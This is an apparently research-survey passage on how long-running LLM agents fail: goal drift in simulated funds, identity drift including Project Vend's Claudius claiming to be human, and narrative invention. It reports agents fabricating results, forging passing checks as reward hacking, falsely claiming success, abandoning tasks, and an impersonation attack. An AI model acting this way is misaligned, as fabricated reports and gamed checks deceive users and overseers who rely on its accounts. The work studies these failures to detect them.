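Agents may drift from the assigned goal because a long temporary phase leaves it tens of thousands of tokens back in the context. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the phase with a single message that repeated one token to the same length. Drift was much lower and barely rose with length, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score.

Arike and colleagues favour a different explanation, pattern-matching, in which the agent continues the behaviour it sees in its context. To test it, they kept the incoming messages from the temporary phase but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these exchanges. The models that had drifted most in the original test also tended to be the most affected, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They call the evidence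 only suggestive.

The random strings are also an odd substitute for the wrong goal. An agent that copies them cannot call its tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without moving towards any other goal. The test shows that agents may copy what is in their context, but is weaker evidence that copying explains why they kept the wrong stocks.

Arike and colleagues ran a better test by deleting the agent's history at the end of the temporary phase while leaving its instructions and portfolio intact. Drift no longer rose with the length of the phase. The portfolio was just as complicated as before, so the earlier increase must have come from something in the history. Together with the repeated-token result, this suggests that the content of the history matters more than its size.

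This is good evidence that one cause of failure requires some history, so long-run failures could have a distinct cause. But the history need not be very long, since GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, or about 18,000 tokens, which is a short run by the standards of *Vending-Bench*. A long run gives the agent more of its own behaviour to copy, and whether this does harm depends on what that behaviour was.

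### Newer models and inherited drift

Arike and colleagues warned that their simulation was too simple to compare future frontier models, and a follow-up supports this. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of fund with models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. These models hardly drifted over 30 steps of pressure. Only the older GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted clearly.

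Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. They scored drift from the state of the portfolio at each step t, so that an agent could recover fully:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{B_{\text{assigned}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

Here B is the amount invested in stocks suited to the assigned goal or the other goal, or the total budget. A fund entirely in the right stocks scores 0 and one entirely in the wrong stocks scores 1. A fund that holds only cash scores 0.5, the same as one split evenly between right and wrong stocks, so this measure cannot identify abandonment either.

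Several models that had resisted pressure from the start did worse when they took over a run that had already drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further over the next ten steps. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason at length before they act, usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. All the models continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different drifted run might have produced a different ranking.

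Fewer models recovered consistently when the inherited history was longer. In a goal-switching version, GPT-4o mini completed a temporary phase and ten further steps before a newer model took over. GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently recovered within ten steps after a 16-step phase, but only GPT-5.1 did after a 32-step phase. Most of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done in the earlier study. The longer history contained both more text and more examples of the wrong behaviour, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

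Some of this apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini struggled to return to the goal when the prompt omitted that the budget included stocks the fund already held, but consistently succeeded when this was included. A person might also have read the original instruction as applying only to new money. Clarifying the prompt made little difference to most other models, so ambiguity does not explain all of the results.

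Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt partway through a run, without announcing the change in the conversation. After 15 steps of maximising profits, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept doing so, while the GPT and Gemini models and the thinking version of Claude switched to low emissions. The models that failed kept pursuing an outdated goal rather than abandoning a current one, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the change.

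A second simulation gave weaker effects. Agents ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room and had to put insured patients first, while deaths and messages from the administration pushed them to treat the sickest first. Almost all the newer models recovered after taking over from a drifted agent, with Qwen3-235B the main exception. Menon and colleagues suggest that the effects may be weaker because the task was simpler, the models had different preferences about the goals, or the runs differed in length. The number of steps cannot explain the difference in the pressure test, where the hospital runs were longer than the trading runs (45 steps against 30). It is also debatable whether an agent that stops putting insured patients first has failed.

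### Abandonment in *Vending-Bench*

The fund simulations show which goal an agent serves but provide little evidence about agents that stop working. The main long-run evidence on that comes from the simulated vending business in *Vending-Bench*. Backlund and Petersson found that every model they tested had some runs that went off course. The causes included misread delivery dates, forgotten orders and long tangents, and the agents rarely recovered.

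The clearest case of abandonment is the run in which the agent misread a delivery date and declared the business closed. The goal was unmet but probably still attainable, since a late delivery does not end a business. The agent had been running the business until then, so it had not finished its work or misunderstood the assignment. It may have thought that giving up was justified, but that belief rested on its own mistake. Doing nothing also cost money, because the business was charged a daily fee.

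A typical run used hundreds of times more text than the context window could hold, so the window was presumably full for most of the run, whether or not the agent was doing well. This would explain why full windows showed no clear correlation with breakdowns, and it means something else must determine when a run breaks down.

The contents of the context window could still matter after the first mistake. Once an agent has declared its business closed, each refusal to continue adds another example to its recent history. If agents copy their own behaviour, as the fund experiments suggest, those refusals could keep the agent from starting again. Copying would explain why agents rarely recover, but it is a weaker explanation of why they first go wrong. Researchers could test this by restoring the business to the day after the closure and comparing how often the agent resumes trading with and without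 the messages about the closure.

The four schemes would preserve different parts of this failure:

| Scheme | What it would probably record | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Premature termination somewhere in the run | The mistaken delivery date, and when the agent stopped |
| TRAIL | A misread tool output, then Goal Deviation at the step where the agent declares the business closed | How long the refusal lasted, if the judge marks only its first instance |
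| HORIZON | False assumption | The fact that the agent stopped working |
| Rahman and colleagues | A root fault in reading the delivery date, then "gave up too early" as a cascade fault | The exact length of the run before the closure, if only the early, middle or late label is kept |

The last scheme preserves the most, but it could still miss a less obvious version of the same failure, in which the agent never declares the business closed but checks its balance every day without ordering stock. Under the codebook's rules, merely reading information is not a mistake, so every daily check might be marked correct. In about 84% of the failed coding and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the final step looked correct on its own. To detect that the agent had given up, an annotator would have to look for the orders it should have placed.

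## Identity drift

Identity drift is an agent's departure from the role or entity it was set up to be. The term covers at least four different failures. Suppose a bike shop has one agent, Mara, instructed to handle returns in short, cheerful messages, and a second agent that books repairs.

| What changes | Example | How long a run it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves its assigned role | Mara helps a customer write a job application | One reply |
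| The agent loses its persona's traits or style | Mara's messages become long and formal | Several turns, since Mara has to show the traits before losing them |
| The agent holds a false belief about what it is | Mara promises to cycle over with the refund | One reply |
| The agent takes over another agent's role | Mara starts booking repairs | One reply, if there is another agent |

None of these failures needs hundreds of steps to occur. A long run might still make each of them more likely, but establishing that would require evidence about rates and causes, which the definitions don't provide. "Belief" is shorthand here, because an annotator sees only what the agent writes about itself and whether its actions are consistent with that.

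An agent can use somebody else's name without identity drift. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" in the simulated software company addressed its next message to Alex, so it apparently did not confuse itself with Alex. The renaming, which took a single action, looks more like a shortcut.

### Where the schemes put it

Of the four main schemes, only MAST has a category for roles. This category, "disobey role specification", fits both an agent that leaves its role and one that takes over another's.

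Cemri and colleagues give examples that are more mundane than the phrase "identity drift" suggests, in which agents overstep their roles without mistaking their identity. In ChatDev, the agent playing chief product officer can end a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4% increase in task success. In HyperAgent, a Navigator that was supposed to find relevant code also worked out a possible fix, but did not tell the Planner.

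Applying the published definitions to the four failures gives roughly these labels:

| Failure | MAST | TRAIL | HORIZON | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the role | Disobey role specification | Instruction Non-compliance or Goal Deviation | Instruction, catastrophic forgetting or memory limitation | "Drifted off task" or "constraint drift" |
| Losing traits or style | None, unless the role's instructions set the style | Instruction Non-compliance | Catastrophic forgetting or memory limitation | "Constraint drift" |
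| False belief about itself | None | Language-only hallucination | False assumption | "Hallucinated facts" |
| Taking over another role | Disobey role specification | Goal Deviation | Instruction | "Scope creep" |

TRAIL would give the same hallucination label to Mara's promise to cycle over and to a wrong date for a battle. The label would be accurate, but a count of these hallucinations would not show how many were about the agent itself.

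In HORIZON, Wang and colleagues describe a case called "Identity Hijack", in which an attacker posed as the agent's owner in a new communication channel and the agent carried out privileged commands without checking. The agent was wrong about who was giving the orders, not about its own identity. In another of their examples of false assumptions, an agent that had been told not to invent personal information filled in a contact form with a made-up name and email address, but it probably didn't think the name was its own.

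The codebook by Rahman and colleagues has no category for roles or identity. Despite its name, "confused entities" refers to mixing up files, variables, entities or versions. "False memory of step" covers events that never happened, and "hallucinated state" covers results that the agent's observations don't support. The categories that never appeared in the traces, such as misplaced blame and underconfidence, also don't cover an agent that mistakes itself for something else.

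### Whether the failure is rare or the tasks hide it

Disobeying a role made up 0.50% of the failures in MAST's April 2025 edition and 1.5% in the later one. All 14 percentages in the April edition fit a total of 601 labels, which would make 0.50% three labels. A trace can get each label only once, so these would be three traces out of roughly 200, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.3% to 4% of runs. Two of the three may be the HyperAgent examples in the paper's appendix.

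The share may be low because agents rarely lose their roles. Rahman and colleagues' results give this some support. Only 48 of the mistakes they classified fitted no category, and the cluster they found among such mistakes was faked success, not lost identity. If coding agents had often claimed to be people, somebody would probably have noticed, although a judge could have filed such claims under "hallucinated facts".

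The other explanation is that benchmark tasks with fixed roles do not trigger the failure. In AppWorld, each agent has the documentation for its own app and the supervisor holds the user's login details, so an agent would struggle to take over another's job. The coding and terminal agents that Rahman and colleagues studied have little persona to lose, and they have few reasons to talk about themselves while debugging.

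MAST would also miss some identity drift, because Cemri and colleagues deliberately left out problems that do not affect whether the result is correct, such as inefficiency. If Mara processed every return correctly but in the wrong tone, the run would contain no failure under MAST.

The explanations probably apply to different failures. Multi-agent systems give agents roles that they can break, so the low share is reasonable evidence that agents seldom overstep their roles in short, structured tasks. It is almost no evidence about lost personas or false beliefs, because MAST has no category for false beliefs and its tasks hardly test personas. A fairer test would keep the agents, roles and number of steps the same, but have half of the agents deal with talkative customers.

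### Measurements in conversations

Most measurements of identity drift come from chats. Li and colleagues (2024) had two chatbots with different instructions talk to each other and found a significant departure from the instructions within eight rounds. They tested models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so the eight-round figure is now mainly of historical interest. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites newer work by Robinette and colleagues, who also found that models follow instructions less well as conversations get longer, across several architectures.

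Li and colleagues suggested that attention decay is part of the cause of the drift. A model uses attention to weigh the text in its context as it produces each token. A 300-token instruction makes up 30% of a 1,000-token context but only 1% of a 30,000-token one, so the instruction may carry less weight as the conversation grows.

Dilution alone does not easily explain the trading experiments by Arike and colleagues, in which filler text of the same length caused much less drift than a real history. Those experiments concerned goals, not personas, and one token repeated thousands of times may be easy for a model to ignore. But the results fit better with another explanation, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* takes from Patel and colleagues (2026). On this account, attention gives a model no way to focus more strongly on the relevant instruction as competing material builds up. The conversation's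 content would then matter as well as its length.

In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024), Choi and colleagues compared nine models. Pairs of agents discussed 36 themes about life, emotions, values and feelings. The researchers analysed the conversations with topic modelling, which finds recurring subjects in text, and with PsychoBench, a set of psychological questionnaires for language models. Larger models drifted more, and giving a model a persona did not clearly help it keep a consistent identity.

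This design measures traits and style. A model whose answers to a personality questionnaire change might still do its job and correctly identify itself as a language model. Choi and colleagues took the themes from a 1997 study of people because these themes make agents talk about their own identity. The subject matter may therefore have contributed as much to the drift they found as the number of turns did.

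### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, looked for persona drift in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are long lists of numbers that a model produces as it processes text, and researchers can average and compare them.

They first had each model play 275 characters, from editor and jester to ghost and hive. Every character answered 240 questions under five different prompts, which gave 1,200 replies. A judge model removed those that did not express the character, and the average activation over the rest became that character's vector. They also recorded the models answering as themselves. The assistant axis is the difference

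$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{r},$$

where the first term is the average activation when the model behaves normally and $\bar{r}$ is the average of the vectors for characters it fully played. Projecting a reply's activations onto this direction shows how close the model is to its usual Assistant persona at that point in a conversation.

The axis seems to reflect a real feature of the models. Lu and colleagues looked for the main ways the characters differed, without labeling which one was the Assistant. The largest difference ran from roles like consultant and reviewer to ones like bard and ghost, and the pattern was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The normal Assistant was almost at one end of that range but nearer the middle on the other differences.

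Lu and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects behaviour by adding it to the model's activations or subtracting it as the model wrote. They asked questions like "Who are you?" in 50 roles, such as lawyer or debugger, that the models usually play while still saying they are AI. When they pushed the models slightly away from the Assistant, the models became more likely to take on the role completely. When they pushed further, the models tended towards a mystical or theatrical style, so the same internal change could alter both how a model writes and what it claims to be.

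In ordinary conversations, coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models near their usual persona, while emotional disclosures and pressure on the models to reflect on their own workings reliably moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted over successive turns until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range along the axis mitigated this.

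This is the best evidence that benchmark tasks fail to reveal persona drift, since the taxonomies are based mostly on coding, maths and other bounded tasks. However, it comes from chats with fairly small open models and does not show how often a working agent would drift. It also suggests that length alone matters less, because a long debugging session may be less likely to cause drift than a short conversation about the model's nature.

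Yan and colleagues (2024), cited in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, found that models gradually stop behaving as a user has asked and return to their defaults, whereas Lu and colleagues describe models moving away from their default. If Mara turned into a generic polite assistant, it would lose its assigned persona while moving closer to the Assistant end of the axis. A study that measured only distance from the Assistant would count this as an improvement.

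### Agents over time and across model changes

*Agent Drift* (2026) gives drift rates for agents over hundreds of interactions, which the chat studies lack, but the rates come from 847 simulated workflows. Detectable drift, defined as a stability score below 0.85, emerged after a median of 73 interactions. The score fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400, but this faster decline is a property of the simulation. The figures also cover changes in behaviour generally, with no separate measure of roles or self-descriptions. They are projections that could be tested on real agents, and they do not show that identity drift speeds up in long runs.

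*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) uses "identity drift" in a fifth sense, to mean a change in an agent's behaviour when its operator replaces the underlying model. Researchers run the unchanged agent several times to see how much its behaviour varies, and count only larger differences as drift. If Mara offered discounts in 10% to 16% of conversations across repeated runs with the old model, a rate of 14% with the new model would not count as drift, but 40% would.

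This kind of drift can happen in a short run, but an agent that works for months is more likely to go through a change of model. The framework also separates what an agent says about itself from what it does, and measures how often the verbal check gives false assurance. In the simulated fund, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have passed such a check, because it named its assigned goal correctly while keeping the wrong stocks. Asking Mara "What is your role?" would be a weak test for the same reason.

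### The shopkeeper that claimed to be a person

The best-known case of an agent losing track of what it was comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop under the name Claudius, and people from Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, did the physical work.

According to Anthropic, the episode began on the afternoon of 31 March 2025 with the imaginary conversation about restocking. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that the colleague Claudius had named did not exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, in person to sign its contract.

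The next morning, Claudius promised to deliver products while wearing a blazer and tie. Staff replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned there that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. After giving staff this explanation, it went back to running the shop normally.

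The episode combines at least two failures. Claudius invented events, and it also developed a false belief about itself. It invented the missing employee on the first afternoon, before it had claimed to be human. It also invented the visit to Evergreen Terrace, which implied that it had a body. By the morning, the false belief was explicit and affected what Claudius promised customers. It then invented something else as it recovered.

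When Claudius claimed to be a person, it was still in its assigned role, at least at first, since delivering orders is part of a shopkeeper's job. In Lu and colleagues' terms, it had gone from playing the role while still identifying as an AI to playing it fully. It may have committed too much to the role, in which case MAST's "disobey role specification" would be the wrong label. Nobody has published Claudius's activations during the episode, so this remains a guess.

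Anthropic treated the episode as an illustration of how unpredictable models can be in long-context settings. Claudius had been trading for weeks, but less than a day passed between its dispute over a conversation with a nonexistent employee and its claim to be wearing a blazer. A dispute over who had said what could also arise in a new shop. The effect of the preceding weeks is unknown because there was only one episode and the run was not repeated.

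Anthropic later reported on a second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer Claude models and had a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. Staff sometimes found that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". These messages resemble the mystical style that Lu and colleagues produced by pushing models far from the Assistant persona. The behavior is closer to a lost persona than to a false belief about having a body, but the agents had also stopped talking about the shop, so an annotator could equally call it goal drift.

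Identity drift is therefore unlikely to be a single failure. Loss of style and false self-descriptions may share a cause, since the same internal change produced both in the steering experiments. An agent that oversteps its job, as HyperAgent's Navigator did, need not have undergone that change. A taxonomy that put all three in one category would combine failures that need different remedies, such as a more stable persona for the first two and clearer limits on the agent's duties for the third.

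## Narrative invention

Narrative invention has two parts: the agent's false account of its own run, and the later steps or reports that rely on it. In one of the TRAIL examples that Deshpande and colleagues published, the agent wrote that it would call its search agent, but its code only printed the request. This falls just short of narrative invention. If the agent had gone on to summarise the search results, it would have invented both an action and a result.

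How much harm a false note can do depends on whether the agent relies on it. If an agent wrongly notes "tests passed" but runs the tests anyway, the note does little harm. The harm can be much greater if the agent skips the tests and submits its work because of the note.

### Hallucinated facts, mistaken inferences and deception

In narrative invention, an agent makes false claims about its own run, so an annotator has to compare those claims with the trace. An annotator can check an ordinary hallucination about the world, such as a wrong date for a battle, in a reference book.

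A mistaken inference starts from real evidence. The *Vending-Bench* agent that closed its business had misread a delivery date. The terminal agent that built a website in the wrong folder had assumed that a command with no output had succeeded, which is often right. But in *Project Vend*, Claudius seems to have had no basis for claiming a conversation with a nonexistent employee. The difference is one of degree, because an agent can also read far too much into weak evidence.

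Deception requires an intent to mislead, which may not be visible in a trace. Suppose an agent writes a function that always returns 0.93 and then reports an accuracy of 93%. It may have forgotten that the number was a placeholder, or it may have been trying to present a fake result as real. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that nobody would check the calculation, deception becomes much more likely. Without such a note, an annotator can establish that the report is false but not why the agent made it.

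### Finer types, and how a falsehood carries forward

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent hallucinations by the stage of the agent's cycle in which they occur. The examples below are invented and concern a bug-fixing agent.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The agent makes a plausible plan that is illogical or unsupported | It plans to repair the login page when the bug report concerns payments |
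| Execution | The agent claims to have completed a stage that it never carried out | It reports a test run but never started one |
| Perception | The agent's record of its environment departs from the real state | It records three failed tests as three passes |
| Memorization | The agent relies on outdated, fabricated or mixed-up memories | Its notes list a fix it never made, so it moves on to the next bug |
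| Communication | Agents exchange inaccurate or fabricated information | It assures a reviewing agent that every test passes |

Execution and memorization hallucinations come closest to narrative invention. The survey's definition of execution hallucination is broader than its two subtypes, which cover choosing a nonexistent or irrelevant tool and calling a tool with wrong, missing or made-up parameters. An agent that reports running a test without having called any tool fits the definition but neither subtype.

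The survey also describes the agent's cycle formally, which helps to explain the second part of narrative invention. The agent begins a step with a belief $b$ about its situation and a memory $m$, and takes an action $a$. The environment moves to a new state $s'$ and returns feedback $r$. The agent then forms an observation, updates its memory and revises its belief. If a prime marks whatever is new and the functions $O$, $M$ and $B$ stand for these three operations, the step is

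$$o' = O(b, a, s'), \qquad m' = M(m, o', a), \qquad b' = B(b, o', m', a, r).$$

The agent's next plan depends on its goal and its new belief. Once "tests passed" enters its memory, every later belief and plan can draw on that entry until the agent corrects it. The agent's current belief also affects how it interprets new observations, so an agent that thinks the tests passed may dismiss a later error message as unrelated.

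This process needs only one further step to do damage. In a longer run, the falsehood can affect more plans, but the mechanism is the same. Lin and colleagues do mention one cause tied to length. On long tasks, agents have to summarise their history, and the summaries can omit or distort details. A summary that shortened "tests still to be run" to "tests run" would create a false account that an agent with its full history might have avoided. There is little evidence on how such errors build up. According to the survey, most studies examine hallucinations within a single cycle, and it leaves their accumulation to future research.

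### What the schemes record

TRAIL's closest categories to narrative invention are language-only and tool-related hallucinations. In one published example, a coding agent claimed that a variable did not seem to contain file paths, although it had not checked. Annotators labelled this a language-only hallucination and rated its impact high. They evidently stretched the category, because the claim was about the agent's own situation rather than real-world knowledge.

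HORIZON's nearest category is false assumption, which Wang and colleagues tag as occurring at any length. But they place similar falsehoods in other categories too:

- **Instruction:** a web agent has to find a product detail that the site does not list, and makes one up.
- **Environment:** after a slow page load, an agent believes that it has opened one user's profile and acts on it, while another user's profile is still on the screen.
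- **Planning error:** an agent presents a comment with few votes as the one with the most.

A count of false assumptions would therefore miss many false accounts.

MAST has no category for fabrication. At best, its verification modes cover an agent's failure to check something. Its "reasoning-action mismatch" category would cover the search that the agent announced but never started, but not the agent's later summary of the made-up results.

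The codebook by Rahman and colleagues has the most relevant labels, including "false memory of step", "hallucinated state" and "unsupported claim", spread over three families. The judge never assigned "inconsistent report", which covers results that contradict the agent's own calculations or observations, or "missed state change", which includes believing in a success that did not happen. This is weak evidence that agents made neither error, since the judge could have put such cases under a similar label.

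The schemes record much less about an agent's later steps that rely on a false claim. TRAIL's annotations do not link one error to a later one, and MAST's yes-or-no labels cannot represent such links.

Wang and colleagues treat HORIZON's categories as overlapping dimensions, so a single trace could receive "false assumption" for the invention and "history error accumulation" for what followed. Their judge, however, assigned "history error accumulation" only once.

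Rahman and colleagues come closest, because their judge also recorded which earlier step caused each cascade fault. Their category "accumulated errors" covers agents that build on a flawed earlier result as if it were correct. A researcher could look for chains that begin with an invented event and end with a bad submission. However, a chain would be incomplete wherever annotators marked a dependent step as correct. Its starting point would also be uncertain, because the two judge models agreed poorly on individual categories.

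### Plausible substitutes in 900 traces

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, found that models often replace a missing item with a plausible alternative. Suppose an agent has to report the sales of Northfield Ltd but finds only Northgate Ltd in the database. The agent gives a false account of its result if it reports Northgate's sales as Northfield's, but it is only guessing if it explains the substitution.

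Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which developed the benchmark used in the study. The traces come from Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, with 30 sampled trials per model in each of ten scenarios. The agents had to create files, copy lines from long texts, calculate statistics or query databases. Roig read all 900 traces without fixed categories and noted recurring patterns. Besides substitution, these were acting before checking, being misled by irrelevant data, and breaking down under load.

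The study is good evidence that this kind of invention can happen without a long run, because each trial was limited to 20 rounds. It is less clear that other annotators would identify the same patterns, since Roig is the only author. The models also ran without extended reasoning, so current agents may behave differently.

Model size had a limited effect on reliability. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, did only slightly better than Granite 4 Small, with 32 billion, on some tasks that involved uncertainty. Roig attributes DeepSeek V3.1's greater reliability mainly to reinforcement learning after its initial training. An older version with the same architecture scored lower.

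### Fabricated reports in a production system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents false accounts that reached a real user. They came from a personal assistant that Wu owns and operates on one Mac. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes, and sends the results by chat. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator looked normal.

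Wu sorted the incidents into five classes by how the error escaped notice. Eighteen of the 22 incidents were ordinary software or operating faults. In one, a finished and tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. The other four belong to a class Wu calls "fail-plausible", in which the system turns an internal error into a coherent but false message.

| Incident | What happened first | What the user received | What produced the falsehood |
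|---|---|---|---|
| Platform crisis | Error messages entered the data that a model had to analyse | An analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | A model |
| Follow-up task | An automatic alert stayed in the chat history | A claim that the assistant had received a follow-up task, with instructions to change the Mac's permissions | A model |
| Weekly review | The call to the model failed | Leftover headings presented as a review | Ordinary software |
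| New release | A list of research papers entered the prompt without an explanation of its purpose | News of a software release that had not happened | A model |

The invented platform crisis began with a malformed character in one of about 290 notes. The character cut off a request to a model, and the server returned an error. A logging function wrote the error message to the same channel as the results, so the store meant for findings filled with error messages. Another model call, instructed to find common themes in that store, produced a story about platform trouble. Sending the log messages to a separate channel kept them out of the findings.

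Wu concludes that the system was at fault and that in all four incidents the model "behaved exactly as trained". This conclusion is useful for prevention, because cleaner data would have stopped the platform crisis, but it is less convincing as an explanation. A model that receives only error messages could report that the data are unusable, and Wu's own remedies include prompts that forbid models to invent facts. In the weekly review, a fallback program, not a model, assembled the false report, and the status file wrongly listed a model as the author.

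The study contains three incidents in which a model wrote a false account, and none clearly required a long run. The assistant had been in operation for weeks or months, but the platform crisis arose within one nightly job. The false follow-up task appeared 36 minutes after the alert. Wu reports silent periods of 13 hours to 60 days, the longest involving a broken backup, but these measure how long a failure went unnoticed, not how long an agent had been working.

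The follow-up task also shows why an invented account can be hard to refute. Weeks later, Wu discovered that missing disk permissions were causing a real problem elsewhere in the system. The model had no basis for its advice, which was roughly relevant only by coincidence. Someone who judged the advice only by whether it helped might have concluded that the model had been right.

People reading the assistant's messages caught about 70% of the 22 incidents. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, largely because of how Wu chose the cases, since anything the tests caught early never became a silent failure. Wu also set up a model to review each day's messages. It found real faults, including a fabrication, but also wrongly flagged a text as cut short.

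These figures come from one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which also helped build the system and draft the paper, and no independent annotator checked their work. The figures also exclude failures that nobody has noticed. The study shows that such fabrications happen and how some arise, but it can't show how common they are elsewhere.

### Faked success in TRAVERSE

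Rahman and colleagues found an unforeseen cluster of faked successes, in which agents wrote placeholder or mock solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. These were most common in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check to expose them.

The paper describes these cases as deception and reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success without doing the task). Reward hacking is the safer label because an annotator can recognise a forged check from the agent's actions. It is harder to tell from the trace whether the agent meant to mislead anyone.

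Nobody has published a count of these fakes. They could outnumber the 48 mistakes that fitted no category (0.7% of the total), because the judge may have filed some under the codebook's existing labels "overfit / hacky fix" (making a check pass superficially) and "premature 'done'" (declaring unfinished work complete). In the biology runs, annotators marked only the first mistake, so any later faking would also be missing from the total.

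Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26% of failed Terminal-Bench runs. That figure is a share of runs and the 0.7% is a share of mistakes, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, the size of the gap suggests how much definitions matter, and makes it unlikely that the 48 uncategorised mistakes include most of the false claims of success.

Most of the fabrication Zhao and colleagues found occurred after a run could no longer recover, so false reports of success may be a late symptom of many failures, even in runs of a few dozen steps. These reports could still matter more in a long deployment, where other jobs or agents may rely on them.

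### Why scores and final steps miss it

Outcome scoring compares the end state of a run with what the task required. If a test checks only whether a file exists or has the right format, an invented result can pass. In one TRAVERSE run, an agent fabricated a result it should have computed, and the benchmark still scored the run as solved. When an agent fails the test, the score records the failure but not whether the agent claimed success.

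*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks working on security-focused tasks. These were security omissions rather than false accounts, but the standard checks missed them too.

Checking an agent's last step is not much better, because its final message can follow sensibly from its notes even when one of those notes is false. Rahman and colleagues call a failed run silent if its last step looked correct. Of the failed software-engineering and terminal runs, 84.1% were silent (a figure caption gives 83.5%). The rate was 70.7% in software engineering and 87.6% in terminal tasks.

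They write that such a run ends as if it had succeeded, but the figure doesn't establish that. A run can also end on a correct step if the agent admits it failed, or if it reaches its step limit while reading a file, because the annotation rules don't count reading as a mistake.

Runs in which annotators found no mistake at any step also automatically count as silent. These made up 50% of the failed software-engineering runs and 43% of the failed terminal runs. If all these percentages describe the same runs, about 41% of the remaining failures in software engineering and 78% in terminal tasks ended on a correct-looking step. A final-step check would still miss many failures, but these figures don't count false reports.

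To detect narrative invention, a reviewer has to compare the agent's claims with what happened earlier in the trace. Models are not yet reliable at a related task, finding the first mistake in a run. The best of the six models that Rahman and colleagues tested located it exactly in 26.8% of faulty software-engineering runs and 32.3% of faulty terminal runs. The best result on the much shorter biology runs was 63.2%. The tasks also differed, so this comparison alone can't show that length caused the drop. Rahman and colleagues report that accuracy also falls with length within each domain, but the figure they cite for this is still a placeholder. If they are right, false accounts would be harder to find in long runs even if agents invented them no more often.

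## Whether long-horizon failure is more than accumulated short-task error

Agents can abandon a goal, leave their role or invent a result within a few steps. Long runs may therefore fail more often only because they offer more chances to go wrong. The case for this view rests on three premises:

- At every step, an agent has some chance of making a mistake.
- Agents rarely repair their mistakes.
- Long tasks need more steps than short ones.

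If all three hold, success falls as tasks get longer, and no special type of failure is needed to explain it.

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and cannot repair a mistake. It then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate $s$:

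$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22. At 99.9%, it has a 50% chance of completing 693. Accumulated error therefore also explains how agents can manage much longer tasks while their scores on short ones barely improve.

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that one mistake does not make another more likely, and that agents never correct themselves. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only to illustrate the arithmetic, and in their own experiments the error rate varied across steps.

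### The constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data on task length. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard, meaning that if it has not failed so far, its chance of failing in the next minute is always the same. Time here is how long a person would need for the task. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 79% of 20-minute tasks.

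The constant-hazard model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that it was a quarter to a sixth as long. Success therefore fell more gently with length than a constant hazard would predict. The two lengths grew at almost the same pace, doubling every 204 and 207 days. A constant hazard would produce that, but so would any success curve that keeps its shape as language models improve.

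Later analyses concluded that the hazard falls during a task. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Hamilton fitted curves that allowed the hazard to rise or fall and found that it fell for both people and models. Ord came to the same view in February 2026. If they are right, an agent that survives the first hour is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first, whereas a failure specific to long runs would make the hazard rise.

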